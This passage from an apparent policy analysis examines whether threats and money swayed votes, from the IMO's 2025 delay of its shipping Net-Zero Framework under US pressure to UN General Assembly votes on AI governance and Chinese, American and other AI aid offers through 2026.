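In April 2025 the IMO approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would have limited the emissions from ships' fuel. According to Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, owners who missed the stricter of two targets would pay $100 for each excess tonne of emissions, and those who missed the looser one would pay $380. A new fund would collect an estimated $11 billion to $12 billion a year and spend it on cleaner fuels and help for poorer countries.

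Such a rule would have had real force. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, a ship that breaks MARPOL, the IMO's pollution treaty, can lose the certificate it needs for insurance and bank loans. Owners therefore have to comply even when they trade with countries that never ratified the treaty.

The April vote was 63 to 16. Dialogue Earth reports 24 abstentions and Gabbatiss 25. China, India, Brazil and the EU's members voted in favour, and Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. Pacific island states were among those that abstained, because they wanted a stronger rule. The United States had left the meeting midway through the week. The vote settled the text only in principle. Adoption was planned for October and would have written it into MARPOL.

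The American campaign began with the walkout. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) describes how it escalated. On 9 April Washington asked other governments to reconsider and warned of "reciprocal measures". Four US departments issued a joint statement in August. On the eve of the October meeting the administration published a list of penalties it was considering for states that supported the framework, including visa restrictions, sanctions and port fees. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that the administration also considered barring ships from American ports.

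Some of the pressure was private. Delegates from a Pacific island state told Dialogue Earth that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific capitals to withdraw their support. A Finnish delegate, Anita Mäkinen, said the main targets were small islands and states with large shipping registers. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), eight European envoys, officials and observers confirmed that delegates had reported threats of personal consequences. One official described summonses to the American embassy in London and threats to family members' visas.

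*IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) reports that on 17 October Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning the meeting for a year, an idea Singapore had raised first. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if four of the 57 had voted no, which would have tied the vote at 53, or if eight of them had abstained. The eight-vote margin was much narrower than the 22 votes by which the Russian AI draft passed its committee in 2026.

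Voting on adjournment instead of adoption probably helped the opponents. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* says adoption needed two thirds of the eligible countries, and judges that the opposition was approaching the third it needed to block adoption. Adjournment took more votes than blocking, but they were easier to get. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* notes that a vote to delay was not always a vote against the framework. A government could tell Washington it had helped stop the rule while telling its own voters it still supported climate action.

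### Who moved, and why

China, India, Kenya and Panama supported the framework in April but voted to delay it in October. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus went from supporting it to abstaining. Some Pacific islands went from abstaining to backing the framework because they now thought a weak rule was better than none.

Changes of mind explain only part of the result. Herbert Engineering names 13 former supporters that backed the delay or abstained. If that list is complete, and all 16 of April's opponents voted for the delay, at least 28 of the 57 votes for it came from states that had abstained or not voted in April. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that 103 countries took part in the April vote and 127 in October. Much of the lobbying may therefore have worked by bringing in governments that had not taken a side in April.

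Researchers at University College London (UCL) at first treated the changes as evidence that the American threats had worked, in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. They were more cautious a week later in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, where they still called American and Saudi pressure "central" but described the full shift as "difficult to decompose".

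The caution seems right, because governments had other reasons to hesitate. A UCL group had estimated that the cost of transporting traded goods could rise by about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea worried about the price of imports and said nobody had explained how the fund would share out its money. Oil exporters would have lost business. China and India, which can resist Washington far more easily than a small island can, may have had reasons of their own.

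The April vote may also have overstated support. Approving a text in principle committed governments to little, but in October they were asked to accept a binding charge. Some governments that vote for non-binding AI safety language might likewise hesitate over an enforceable version, even without pressure from a donor.

The threats probably still mattered, though nobody can say how many votes they changed. The vote was close enough for a few governments to decide it, the threats were specific, and several diplomats described them independently.

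### What happened in 2026

Support for the framework recovered once the immediate pressure had passed. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, UCL's account of the IMO committee's meeting in late April and early May 2026, counts 59 states that accepted the original text as the basis for further work. Five of them had voted for the delay in October, and another ten had abstained or taken no position. Two states moved against the framework. A rival proposal from Argentina and others, with no charge on emissions and no fund, had 24 supporters.

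The fund seems to have interested many of the countries that had backed the delay or abstained. Sixteen of them joined the discussion of the fund and of rewards for clean fuels at a working meeting in April 2026, according to the UCL readout in Sea and Job. Only four countries refused to engage. The fund is a side payment, like the Montreal Protocol's fund. But its rules were unfinished in October 2025, so governments could not know what they would receive, while the United States had spelled out its penalties.

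The recovery did not lead to adoption. In September 2026 the framework came through another round of talks largely intact despite further American pressure, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But a working group that met just before the December meeting did not agree on a text. Several delegations argued that MARPOL's air pollution rules could not include compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The IMO then gave the day set aside for an adoption vote to its regular committee, and no vote took place.

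The committee instead approved a weaker outline as the basis for new talks in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes. The outline replaces the two targets with a single one, to be split at an unspecified later date. It also lets companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping projects that might earn them a return. Ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than under the original plan.

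Most states had supported the core of the original design even in December, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said there was no vote because forcing a decision that damaged unity could make it harder to agree on how to apply the rules (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

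Something similar had happened early in 2025, before the American campaign took hold. More than 60 countries supported a flat levy on every tonne of emissions and, according to one analysis that Gabbatiss cites, could probably have won a vote, but they gave up the levy in search of broader agreement. When countries habitually seek consensus, a determined minority can weaken a text without buying a majority, and the same could happen to an AI text in the General Assembly.

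### Threats compared with payments

Aid can influence only governments that receive it. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus do not depend on American aid, so none of the aid studies could have predicted their abstentions. But they rely on shipping, and their ships need American ports. The United States cut most of its aid programmes in 2025 but still controls access to its market and its visas.

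Threats also cost the sender less than aid when they work. If changing a vote takes something worth $20 million to the government concerned, winning over 30 states with aid would cost $600 million. Threatening each of them with $20 million in port fees would cost almost nothing if all 30 gave way. If they refused, the sender would have to disrupt its own trade or lose credibility. The United States never faced that choice, because the adjournment prevented a vote on adoption.

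The threats were easier to believe than most threats to cut aid. The Trump administration had imposed sweeping tariffs earlier in 2025, so governments had recently seen it accept economic costs to pressure others. The vote was also public, so the administration could see which governments had defied it.

Threatening a diplomat's family visa gives the diplomat a private reason to argue for one side, whereas aid and port fees affect a whole country, and its government can weigh them against the national interest. Eldar calls a threat direct coercion rather than vote buying if international law forbids the threatened act. Governments have wide freedom to refuse visas, so even the personal threats may not meet that definition.

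Payments may hold a coalition together better than threats do. Five states that had voted for the delay had returned to the framework by May 2026, when no adoption vote was imminent. Some Pacific states hardened their position despite the pressure. But the framework's opponents did not need a lasting majority. Their one successful vote in October had reopened a finished text, and they kept what they had gained from the delay.

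This is a single case, and nobody can separate the effect of the threats from everything else that happened that autumn. It is also unusual because the framework would have charged ship owners directly and raised costs for American companies and consumers. Washington and Beijing have much less reason to threaten anyone over a non-binding resolution on AI, which charges nobody. They would have a reason if a binding rule limited which AI systems companies could build or sell. Countries that rely on foreign chips or cloud computing would then be as exposed to threats as shipowning states were in October 2025.

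## How states have voted on AI, 2024 to 2026

The General Assembly has never voted on a binding AI rule comparable to the one for shipping. Since 2024 it has adopted non-binding texts on civilian and military AI, set up the scientific panel and appointed its members. The table lists the main decisions up to early December 2026, with votes shown in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Date | Subject | Sponsor | Result | Main content |
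|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | United States | Consensus | Safety provisions, access and training |
| July 2024 | Building AI capacity in poorer countries | China | Consensus | Access and training |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 166–3–15 | Talks on limits |
| December 2024 | Military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | 159–2–5 | Gathering views on risks |
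| August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica led the talks | Consensus | Study of risks, policy talks, access |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Mexico and others | 118–9–44 | Human control |
| December 2025 | Military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | 167–5–5 | Talks on risks and safeguards |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 164–6–7 | Talks on limits |
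| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | Secretary-General's list | 117–2–2 | Appointments only |
| November 2026 (committee) | AI governance and development | Russia | 79–57–47 | UN process and access |

### Safety provisions and who voted on them

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, came in March 2024. States agreed that AI should be human-centred from design to use, China News Service reported. They also encouraged one another to test systems and look for risks before release. China's resolution that July dealt mainly with skills training and access to technology. Each government supported the other's resolution. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, so the record does not show which states made concessions on the wording.

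States also created the panel by consensus. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but still wanted strong support for training, according to a UN press release. The United States did not ask for a vote on the panel, although at the same meeting it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only no vote. Six months later, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" and demanded a vote on its members.

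None of the recorded votes in the table concerned a safety provision for civilian AI. The strongest safety provision that states have voted on concerns nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other two military texts of 2025 mostly set up further discussion. One led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

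Russia's November 2026 draft had 13 paragraphs and left out military AI. Kommersant quotes a passage on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to EconoTimes, the rest mostly affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue.

The United States objected mainly that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected mainly that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. A vote for or against the draft therefore does not reliably show whether a government wanted strict safety rules or none. The plenary had apparently not voted on the draft by 5 December.

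The First Committee, which handles disarmament, probably also voted again on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026. An undated announcement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, gives a total that matches neither the committee's 2024 vote (161 in favour) nor its 2025 vote (156).

Governments also negotiate over autonomous weapons outside the General Assembly, in a forum that works by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to more talks, aiming for regulations by 2028, but made no firm commitment to limit the weapons. Russian opposition had weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia's side had lost the Assembly's last two plenary votes on the subject by more than 150 votes each. Under consensus, Russia could change the outcome without persuading or paying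 any other government.

### Who missed the February vote

Only 121 of the 193 UN member states voted on the panel's appointment in February 2026. The press release names the two states that voted no (the United States and Paraguay) and the two that abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine), but not the 72 that recorded no vote.

In its speech, Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU's members and 15 other states, including Canada, Israel and South Korea. Ukraine, one of these 42 states, abstained. If the other 41 voted yes, all 72 absentees were among the remaining 151 UN members, and nearly half of those members missed the vote. Most of the absentees were therefore probably developing countries, even though the panel's supporters had said it would benefit them.

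Unpaid dues can explain only a few of these absences. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its Assembly vote when it owes at least two years' contributions. At the February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to fall below that limit. Ten weeks before that meeting, 181 states had voted on a disarmament text, so at most 12 could have lacked a vote then. New bills fall due each January, which may have cost a few more states their vote. In November 2026, 183 states voted on the Russian draft.

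Donors could gain a vote unusually cheaply by paying the arrears of a friendly government that has lost its UN vote, since the smallest contributors owe the regular budget only about $35,000 a year. There is no sign that anyone did this in February.

Some governments may have stayed away to avoid choosing between the United States and most other members. Morse and Coggins's same-day test for strategic absences cannot show whether they did, because the panel appointment seems to have been the only recorded vote at that meeting.

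Ordinary absence probably accounts for most of the 72 absences. The August 2025 vote on cooperation with the former Soviet republics had 59 absentees, and the vote on International Coffee Day, which few governments had any political reason to avoid, had 41. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, so a small mission had little reason to send a delegate. If caution mattered, it probably explains some of the 13 to 31 absences beyond those in the other two votes.

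A state's absence from a committee vote is also a poor guide to its position. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post on the 2024 vote, notes that Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their yes votes in the plenary, a month after the committee vote.

### When the United States changed sides

The General Assembly's votes on similar military AI texts in 2024 and 2025 come close to an experiment, because the United States voted yes the first time and no the second. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the US explanation that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology.

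When the United States switched its vote from yes to no, hardly any recipients of American money followed, as some should have if that money controlled many votes on AI. Yes votes still rose from 159 to 167. No votes rose from two to five, as Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia.

Votes on autonomous weapons changed in a similar way. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting no that year and 15 states as abstaining. In 2025 Burundi and the United States also voted no, Israel moved from abstaining to no, and Argentina abstained. Eight of the 2024 abstainers, including Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine, neither opposed the text nor abstained in 2025. If they voted yes, they moved towards the text as Washington moved away from it, although Ukraine and the Baltic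 states depend heavily on American military support.

The comparison shows that aid recipients did not automatically vote with Washington, though they might have done so under serious pressure. Both texts passed by such wide margins that lobbying would have been largely pointless, and Washington was cancelling aid at the time, so it had less aid to threaten to withdraw.

### Ten states with close financial ties

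Any effect of money on votes should be easiest to see in governments that rely heavily on one donor or lender. The next table covers seven states with close financial or military ties to the United States and three with large debts to China. The UN's summaries of the first three votes name only the states that voted no or abstained, so "yes or missed" means a state is on neither list. News reports named only some of the states that voted on the Russian draft.

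| State | Financial tie | Autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 | Military AI, Dec 2025 | AI panel, Feb 2026 | Russian draft, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States* | | No | No | No | No |
| Argentina | US currency swap | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or missed | Not reported |
| Egypt | US military aid | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes |
| Israel | US military aid | No | No | Yes or missed | Not reported |
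| Jordan | US budget and military aid | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Not reported |
| Micronesia | US treaty payments | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Not reported |
| Palau | US treaty payments | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Not reported |
| Ukraine | US military and economic aid | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Abstained | Not reported |
| *China* | | Abstained | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes |
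| Angola | Chinese loans | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Not reported |
| Laos | Chinese loans | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Not reported |
| Zambia | Chinese loans | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Yes or missed | Abstained |

Only 16 states missed each of the December votes, so nearly all the uncertain entries in those two columns are probably yes votes. The February column is much less certain.

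Micronesia and Palau are the most useful cases, because treaty payments from the United States supply much of their public money. On the morning of the December votes, they were among only six states, including the United States, that opposed a text calling on Israel to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But neither opposed the texts on military AI or autonomous weapons, or abstained on them. Both had a delegate in the hall, so they probably voted yes. If Washington cared less about AI than about Israel, this fits the earlier finding that governments tend to move towards the US position on the votes Washington cares about most.

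Israel and Argentina sided with the United States more often, though Israel joined the statement that Cyprus read out in February welcoming the panel. Argentina opposed the text on nuclear command and abstained on the other two, within weeks of receiving a $20 billion currency swap from the US Treasury. The timing suggests that the swap bought these votes, but it may equally have rewarded existing alignment, because President Javier Milei had moved Argentina's foreign policy towards Washington's well before the money arrived.

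Ukraine abstained in February, objecting to a Russian-nominated expert who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. This stated reason was unrelated to American aid.

Angola, Laos and Zambia did not join China in abstaining on autonomous weapons. The other abstainers were Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, none of them among the poor countries in Africa and Southeast Asia that owe China most. Beijing may never have asked its borrowers for support on this text, so their votes show only that borrowing did not lead them to follow China unprompted.

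### Paraguay, Burundi and Zambia

Paraguay was the only state to vote with the United States against the panel's members. It also opposed the Russian draft in November, but so did 56 others, including Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Paraguay recognises Taiwan and so has little Chinese finance to lose, but this cannot fully explain its vote, because none of Taiwan's other diplomatic partners voted no or abstained in February.

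Paraguay does not always vote with Washington either. The UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that Paraguay voted for a text against an arms race in space that only Israel and the United States opposed. It abstained on two texts about the Middle East that Washington voted against. Its February vote was therefore unusual. Paraguay may have cast it as a favour to Washington or in the hope of something in return, or its conservative government may dislike UN bodies with broad mandates. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason.

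Burundi voted against all three military AI texts in December 2025. It had not opposed the autonomous weapons text or the military AI text a year earlier. Its change of position coincided with the American one, but Russia also opposed all three texts in 2025, so either American or Russian influence could explain Burundi's votes.

Russia co-sponsored the text on an arms race in space, the United States opposed it, and Burundi voted yes. This is only slight evidence that Burundi leans towards Moscow, because almost every other state also voted yes. Such a leaning does not explain why Burundi changed its position between 2024 and 2025, since Russia's stayed the same.

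Zambia abstained on the Russian draft. According to EconoTimes, it did so because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, and China is its largest government creditor. China voted yes and most Western governments voted no, so Zambia's abstention fits both Steinwand's findings on debtors in default and the common agency model.

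Zambia's own explanation was also about money, but money for something related to the vote. If a donor covered the costs of poorer countries' delegations and Zambia then voted yes, the payment would look more like the Montreal Protocol's fund than vote buying. It would also be much smaller than the cost of a railway. Luongo's theory allows a less flattering reading, in which a government that already likes a text withholds its support until someone offers to pay.

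### Bloc loyalty and national interest

Older loyalties and self-interest account for more of these votes than any known payment. Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The resolution received 118 yes votes, and one supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons received 119 on the same morning. The two groups of supporters may not be identical, but the similar totals suggest that governments were mostly repeating their views on nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the states that opposed or abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons were investing heavily in military AI.

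Bloc membership explains some votes better than others. The EU appears to have voted together against the Russian draft, but the Group of 77 did not vote together. In February, Uruguay spoke for the group in favour of developing countries' role in AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote, yet among the group's members Paraguay voted no and Tunisia abstained. In November, the Russian draft received only 79 yes votes. The group has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not support a text that Russia had presented as a defence of their interests.

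Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI should be "technology for all" and that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations. Cuba argued in the debate that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Governments that believe these arguments had enough reason to vote yes without being paid.

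The list of supporters also makes vote buying less likely. Russia is not a large aid donor. Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, named Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the states that voted yes. Brazil, India and Qatar do not depend on Chinese finance, and Qatar hosts a large American air base. Burkina Faso, one of Russia's four co-sponsors, is poorer, but its military government had already turned to Moscow for security help.

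Some governments also took the lead despite their financial and diplomatic ties to the United States or China. The UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists El Salvador and Kiribati among the sponsors of the nuclear command text. El Salvador is one of the Trump administration's closest partners in Latin America, but the United States opposed the text. El Salvador also co-chairs the Global Dialogue, which Washington considers an overreach. Kiribati switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019, but China did not vote for the text.

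Interest and bloc loyalty can overlap with the influence of money on a state's votes. Poverty may lead a government both to want access to AI and to depend on a donor. To separate these effects, a study would need to compare equally poor countries with different donors, which studies of ordinary Assembly votes show is hard.

### Why a handful of votes cannot settle it

The table of AI decisions contains seven recorded votes, and only two of them concern civilian AI. Carter and Stone analyzed thousands of individual votes, and Chiou and colleagues still disputed their results.

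Even a large effect of Chinese lending would be hard to detect in a single vote. Suppose 120 developing countries vote on a text that China supports, half of them have borrowed heavily from China, and heavy borrowing raises the chance of a yes vote from 55% to 65%. On average, 39 of the heavy borrowers and 33 of the others would vote yes. That gap of ten percentage points has a standard error of about nine, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 370 countries in each group, or more than six votes of this kind. In practice it would take more, because governments tend to vote the same way on similar texts, so each new vote adds less information than the first.

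Only Paraguay joined the United States in the vote on the panel, so any statistical estimate of what leads a state to do so would depend on that one case. Even a large sample would not help much with votes this lopsided.

Researchers also lack complete funding data for this period. The AidData release that Caiazzo and colleagues used ends in 2021, before the Assembly adopted anything on AI, and detailed figures for Western aid usually appear about a year late. Promises made in private may never appear in either source.

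Governments' interest in AI is also growing fast. In the general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change. A government that hardly noticed an AI text in 2024 may now have a settled position on AI, which would make its vote harder to buy. Or it may have learned that donors care about the subject, which would give it a reason to ask for more.

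The plenary vote on the Russian draft should offer a better comparison, because the same governments will vote on the same text a few weeks after the committee did. In 2025 the two stages differed mainly in attendance. On autonomous weapons, for example, yes votes rose from 156 in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) to 164 in plenary, while no votes and abstentions together stayed at 13.

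The Central African Republic was an exception. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* does not list it among the eight states that opposed the text on nuclear command, but the country voted no in the plenary. It may have missed the committee vote or changed its position. If a state that voted on the Russian draft in committee switches its vote in the plenary, researchers will need to search only a few weeks of aid, loans and diplomatic contacts for the cause.

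## Money and technology offered to states in the name of AI

The voting record alone can't show whether money has changed votes on AI, but the offers themselves provide further evidence. For each offer, it helps to know whether anyone has reported a link to a vote, whether the recipient's support came before or after the offer, and whether the donor could still withdraw the help, since a donor can bargain only with what it has not yet handed over.

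### Chinese training places and regional centres

China launched its AI capacity-building action plan in September 2024, two months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on the same subject by consensus. That December, China and Zambia set up a group of friends on AI capacity-building, an informal caucus of UN members.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China will also let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, and develop AI centres with six groups of states, including ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and the BRICS group of emerging economies. The ministry gives no sums and mentions no condition about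 votes.

The training is worth little to any one government. If China shared the 5,000 places evenly among 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year over five years. At an assumed $20,000 a place, that would be worth about $150,000 a year. By comparison, Chen's very imprecise estimate for governments that chaired ASEAN or the African Union was an extra $90 million from Chinese agencies in a single year. A few places could still matter if the officials who attend later write their country's position on AI, but that would be persuasion rather than vote buying.

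The regional centres are poorly suited to buying individual votes, because China can't easily exclude one member of a bloc for voting against it. They may be more useful for influencing a bloc's common positions, and China may have a say in which member hosts a centre. The weather system is easier to withdraw if it depends on Chinese servers or updates. But cutting off storm warnings over a UN vote would badly damage China's reputation, so few governments would believe a threat to do so.

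In October 2026 China released a progress report on the action plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Asked about the report, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fairer global governance required efforts to "strengthen the representation and voice of developing countries", according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Guo connected training with influence over global rules but did not ask for votes. African governments already tend to vote with China, so China would probably benefit if they had a larger say, without paying for any particular vote.

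People at the forum also issued a joint statement, the Xiong'an Vision. 人民网, the People's Daily's website, posted the Chinese text on Tencent News as *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026). The signatories were academics, politicians, businesspeople and others from 97 countries and international organisations, so the statement commits no government. They wanted the UN to be the main platform for governing AI, and humans always to keep control of the technology. They asked for more money for developing countries in their point on climate change, but not in their point on AI.

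### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025 but did not secure formal approval that year (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

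The signing came one day before Xi announced the training places, but this proves little because Chinese diplomats could have described the offers to governments beforehand. The offers were also open to developing countries in general, so a government did not have to join WAICO to benefit.

Any state can join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and its agreement sets no conditions about values or systems of government, according to Developing Telecoms. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches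 Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Its functions also include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states.

SESEC lists 37 members, including the eight that joined soon after the ceremony. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa are among them, but no major American ally is. Of the three heavily indebted borrowers whose AI votes appear in the earlier table, Laos and Zambia joined and Angola did not. Thailand is not on the list, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony. Neither large Chinese loans nor friendly relations with Beijing guaranteed that a government would join.

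WAICO itself probably had no money to offer before the UN committee voted on Russia's draft in late November. China's legislature had ratified the agreement only on 6 November. China was the first member to do so, and a spokesman said three days later that China was still working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

WAICO members also supplied fewer than half of the votes for the draft. By then the organisation had 38 founding members, including Zambia, which abstained. Even if the other 37 all voted yes, 42 of the 79 yes votes came from outside the organisation.

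WAICO could still become a useful caucus for China. The committee recorded 136 yes and no votes, so a majority would have been 69, and 38 WAICO members voting together would have supplied more than half of that. Japan allegedly recruited countries to the whaling commission for their votes, but WAICO's members already had votes at the UN, so China would gain only coordination among existing voters.

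SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure finance abroad, and says it is unclear whether members will have real choices or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. That will depend partly on whether WAICO helps them buy technology from several countries or mainly from China.

### Data centres that China has financed

China's 2025 action plan on AI governance, as translated by Sinocism, promises faster construction of clean power, networks, computing facilities and data centres around the world, with particular attention to the global South. Because a plan of this kind is not a loan, older projects are better evidence of what China has financed.

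In 2021, Senegal opened a national data centre built with Huawei's help and a Chinese loan of about $83 million, Reuters reported. Senegal's president ordered officials to move government data there from foreign servers. In 2019, Kenya had agreed to a Chinese-financed data centre and smart-city project worth about $170 million. Both countries became founding members of WAICO.

The loans came five and seven years before those countries joined, and neither has a publicly known condition about UN votes. They may have made joining more attractive by giving officials years of contact with Chinese suppliers. But Lesotho and Nicaragua also joined, while several African countries with large Chinese debts did not. China can no longer withdraw the money, though it may still influence maintenance and upgrades of what the loans financed.

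### American chips and exports

The United States has a different source of leverage because American companies design most of the advanced chips that AI needs, and the US government restricts their export to some countries. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, through which federal agencies help groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, cloud computing, AI models and applications abroad, partly with government finance.

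The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. This aim is explicitly political, but it concerns suppliers, and the order sets no condition about UN votes. Similarly, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, in April 2024, G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

The closest thing to a reported exchange of AI technology for political support also involves the Emirates. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United States relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the country following its support in the Iran conflict. "Following" may describe only the order of events, and the support concerned a war rather than a UN vote. Because the support came first, the change looks more like a reward than an inducement, though Washington could tighten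 the curbs again.

Chips are less useful for influencing most General Assembly votes than this case might suggest, because the countries that buy many advanced chips are mostly rich or large. A small, poor state with no big data centre has few chip orders to lose, and Washington would probably have more influence over it through cloud services, aid or visas.

### Other donors and the UN fund

Japan and the United Arab Emirates have also made offers to Africa. At a summit with African leaders in August 2025, Japan promised to train 30,000 people in AI over three years, six times as many as China promised to train for developing countries over five years. In November 2025 the Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Neither promise had a publicly stated voting condition. The offers also weaken any Chinese threat to withhold training, since African governments can seek it elsewhere.

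Development banks have also begun to offer money for AI. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes a meeting in Abidjan that October to move the initiative from launch to delivery, so its headline figure was a poor guide to what governments had received by then.

The earlier findings on the World Bank suggest that development bank loans may carry political influence, but no study has tested this for AI lending.

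In 2024, a UN advisory body made seven recommendations, including a global AI fund and a network for building AI capacity, according to Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The General Assembly's August 2025 resolution created two of the other proposed bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but not the fund. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a fund.

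A pooled fund would make it harder for one donor to punish a recipient for its vote, because the money would come from many governments. It would resemble the Montreal Protocol's fund if governments wrote it into an agreement and published the rules for distributing the money. But the largest contributors could still threaten not to renew their payments, or use their influence over the fund's board to favour friendly countries. Equal representation on the board and fixed criteria for grants would reduce that risk.

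### Why computing gives more lasting leverage

Invented figures can illustrate the difference between a grant and computing access. Suppose a donor offers a country $50 million of help in one of four forms, and moving the country's public services from the donor's cloud to another supplier's would cost the country $25 million. The table shows what the country would lose, in millions of dollars, if the donor stopped helping.

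| Form of help | Loss if the donor stops after two years | Loss if the donor stops after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Grant paid at once | 0 | 0 |
| Grant paid in five yearly instalments | 30 | 0 |
| Finished building | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud computing for five years | 55 | 25 |

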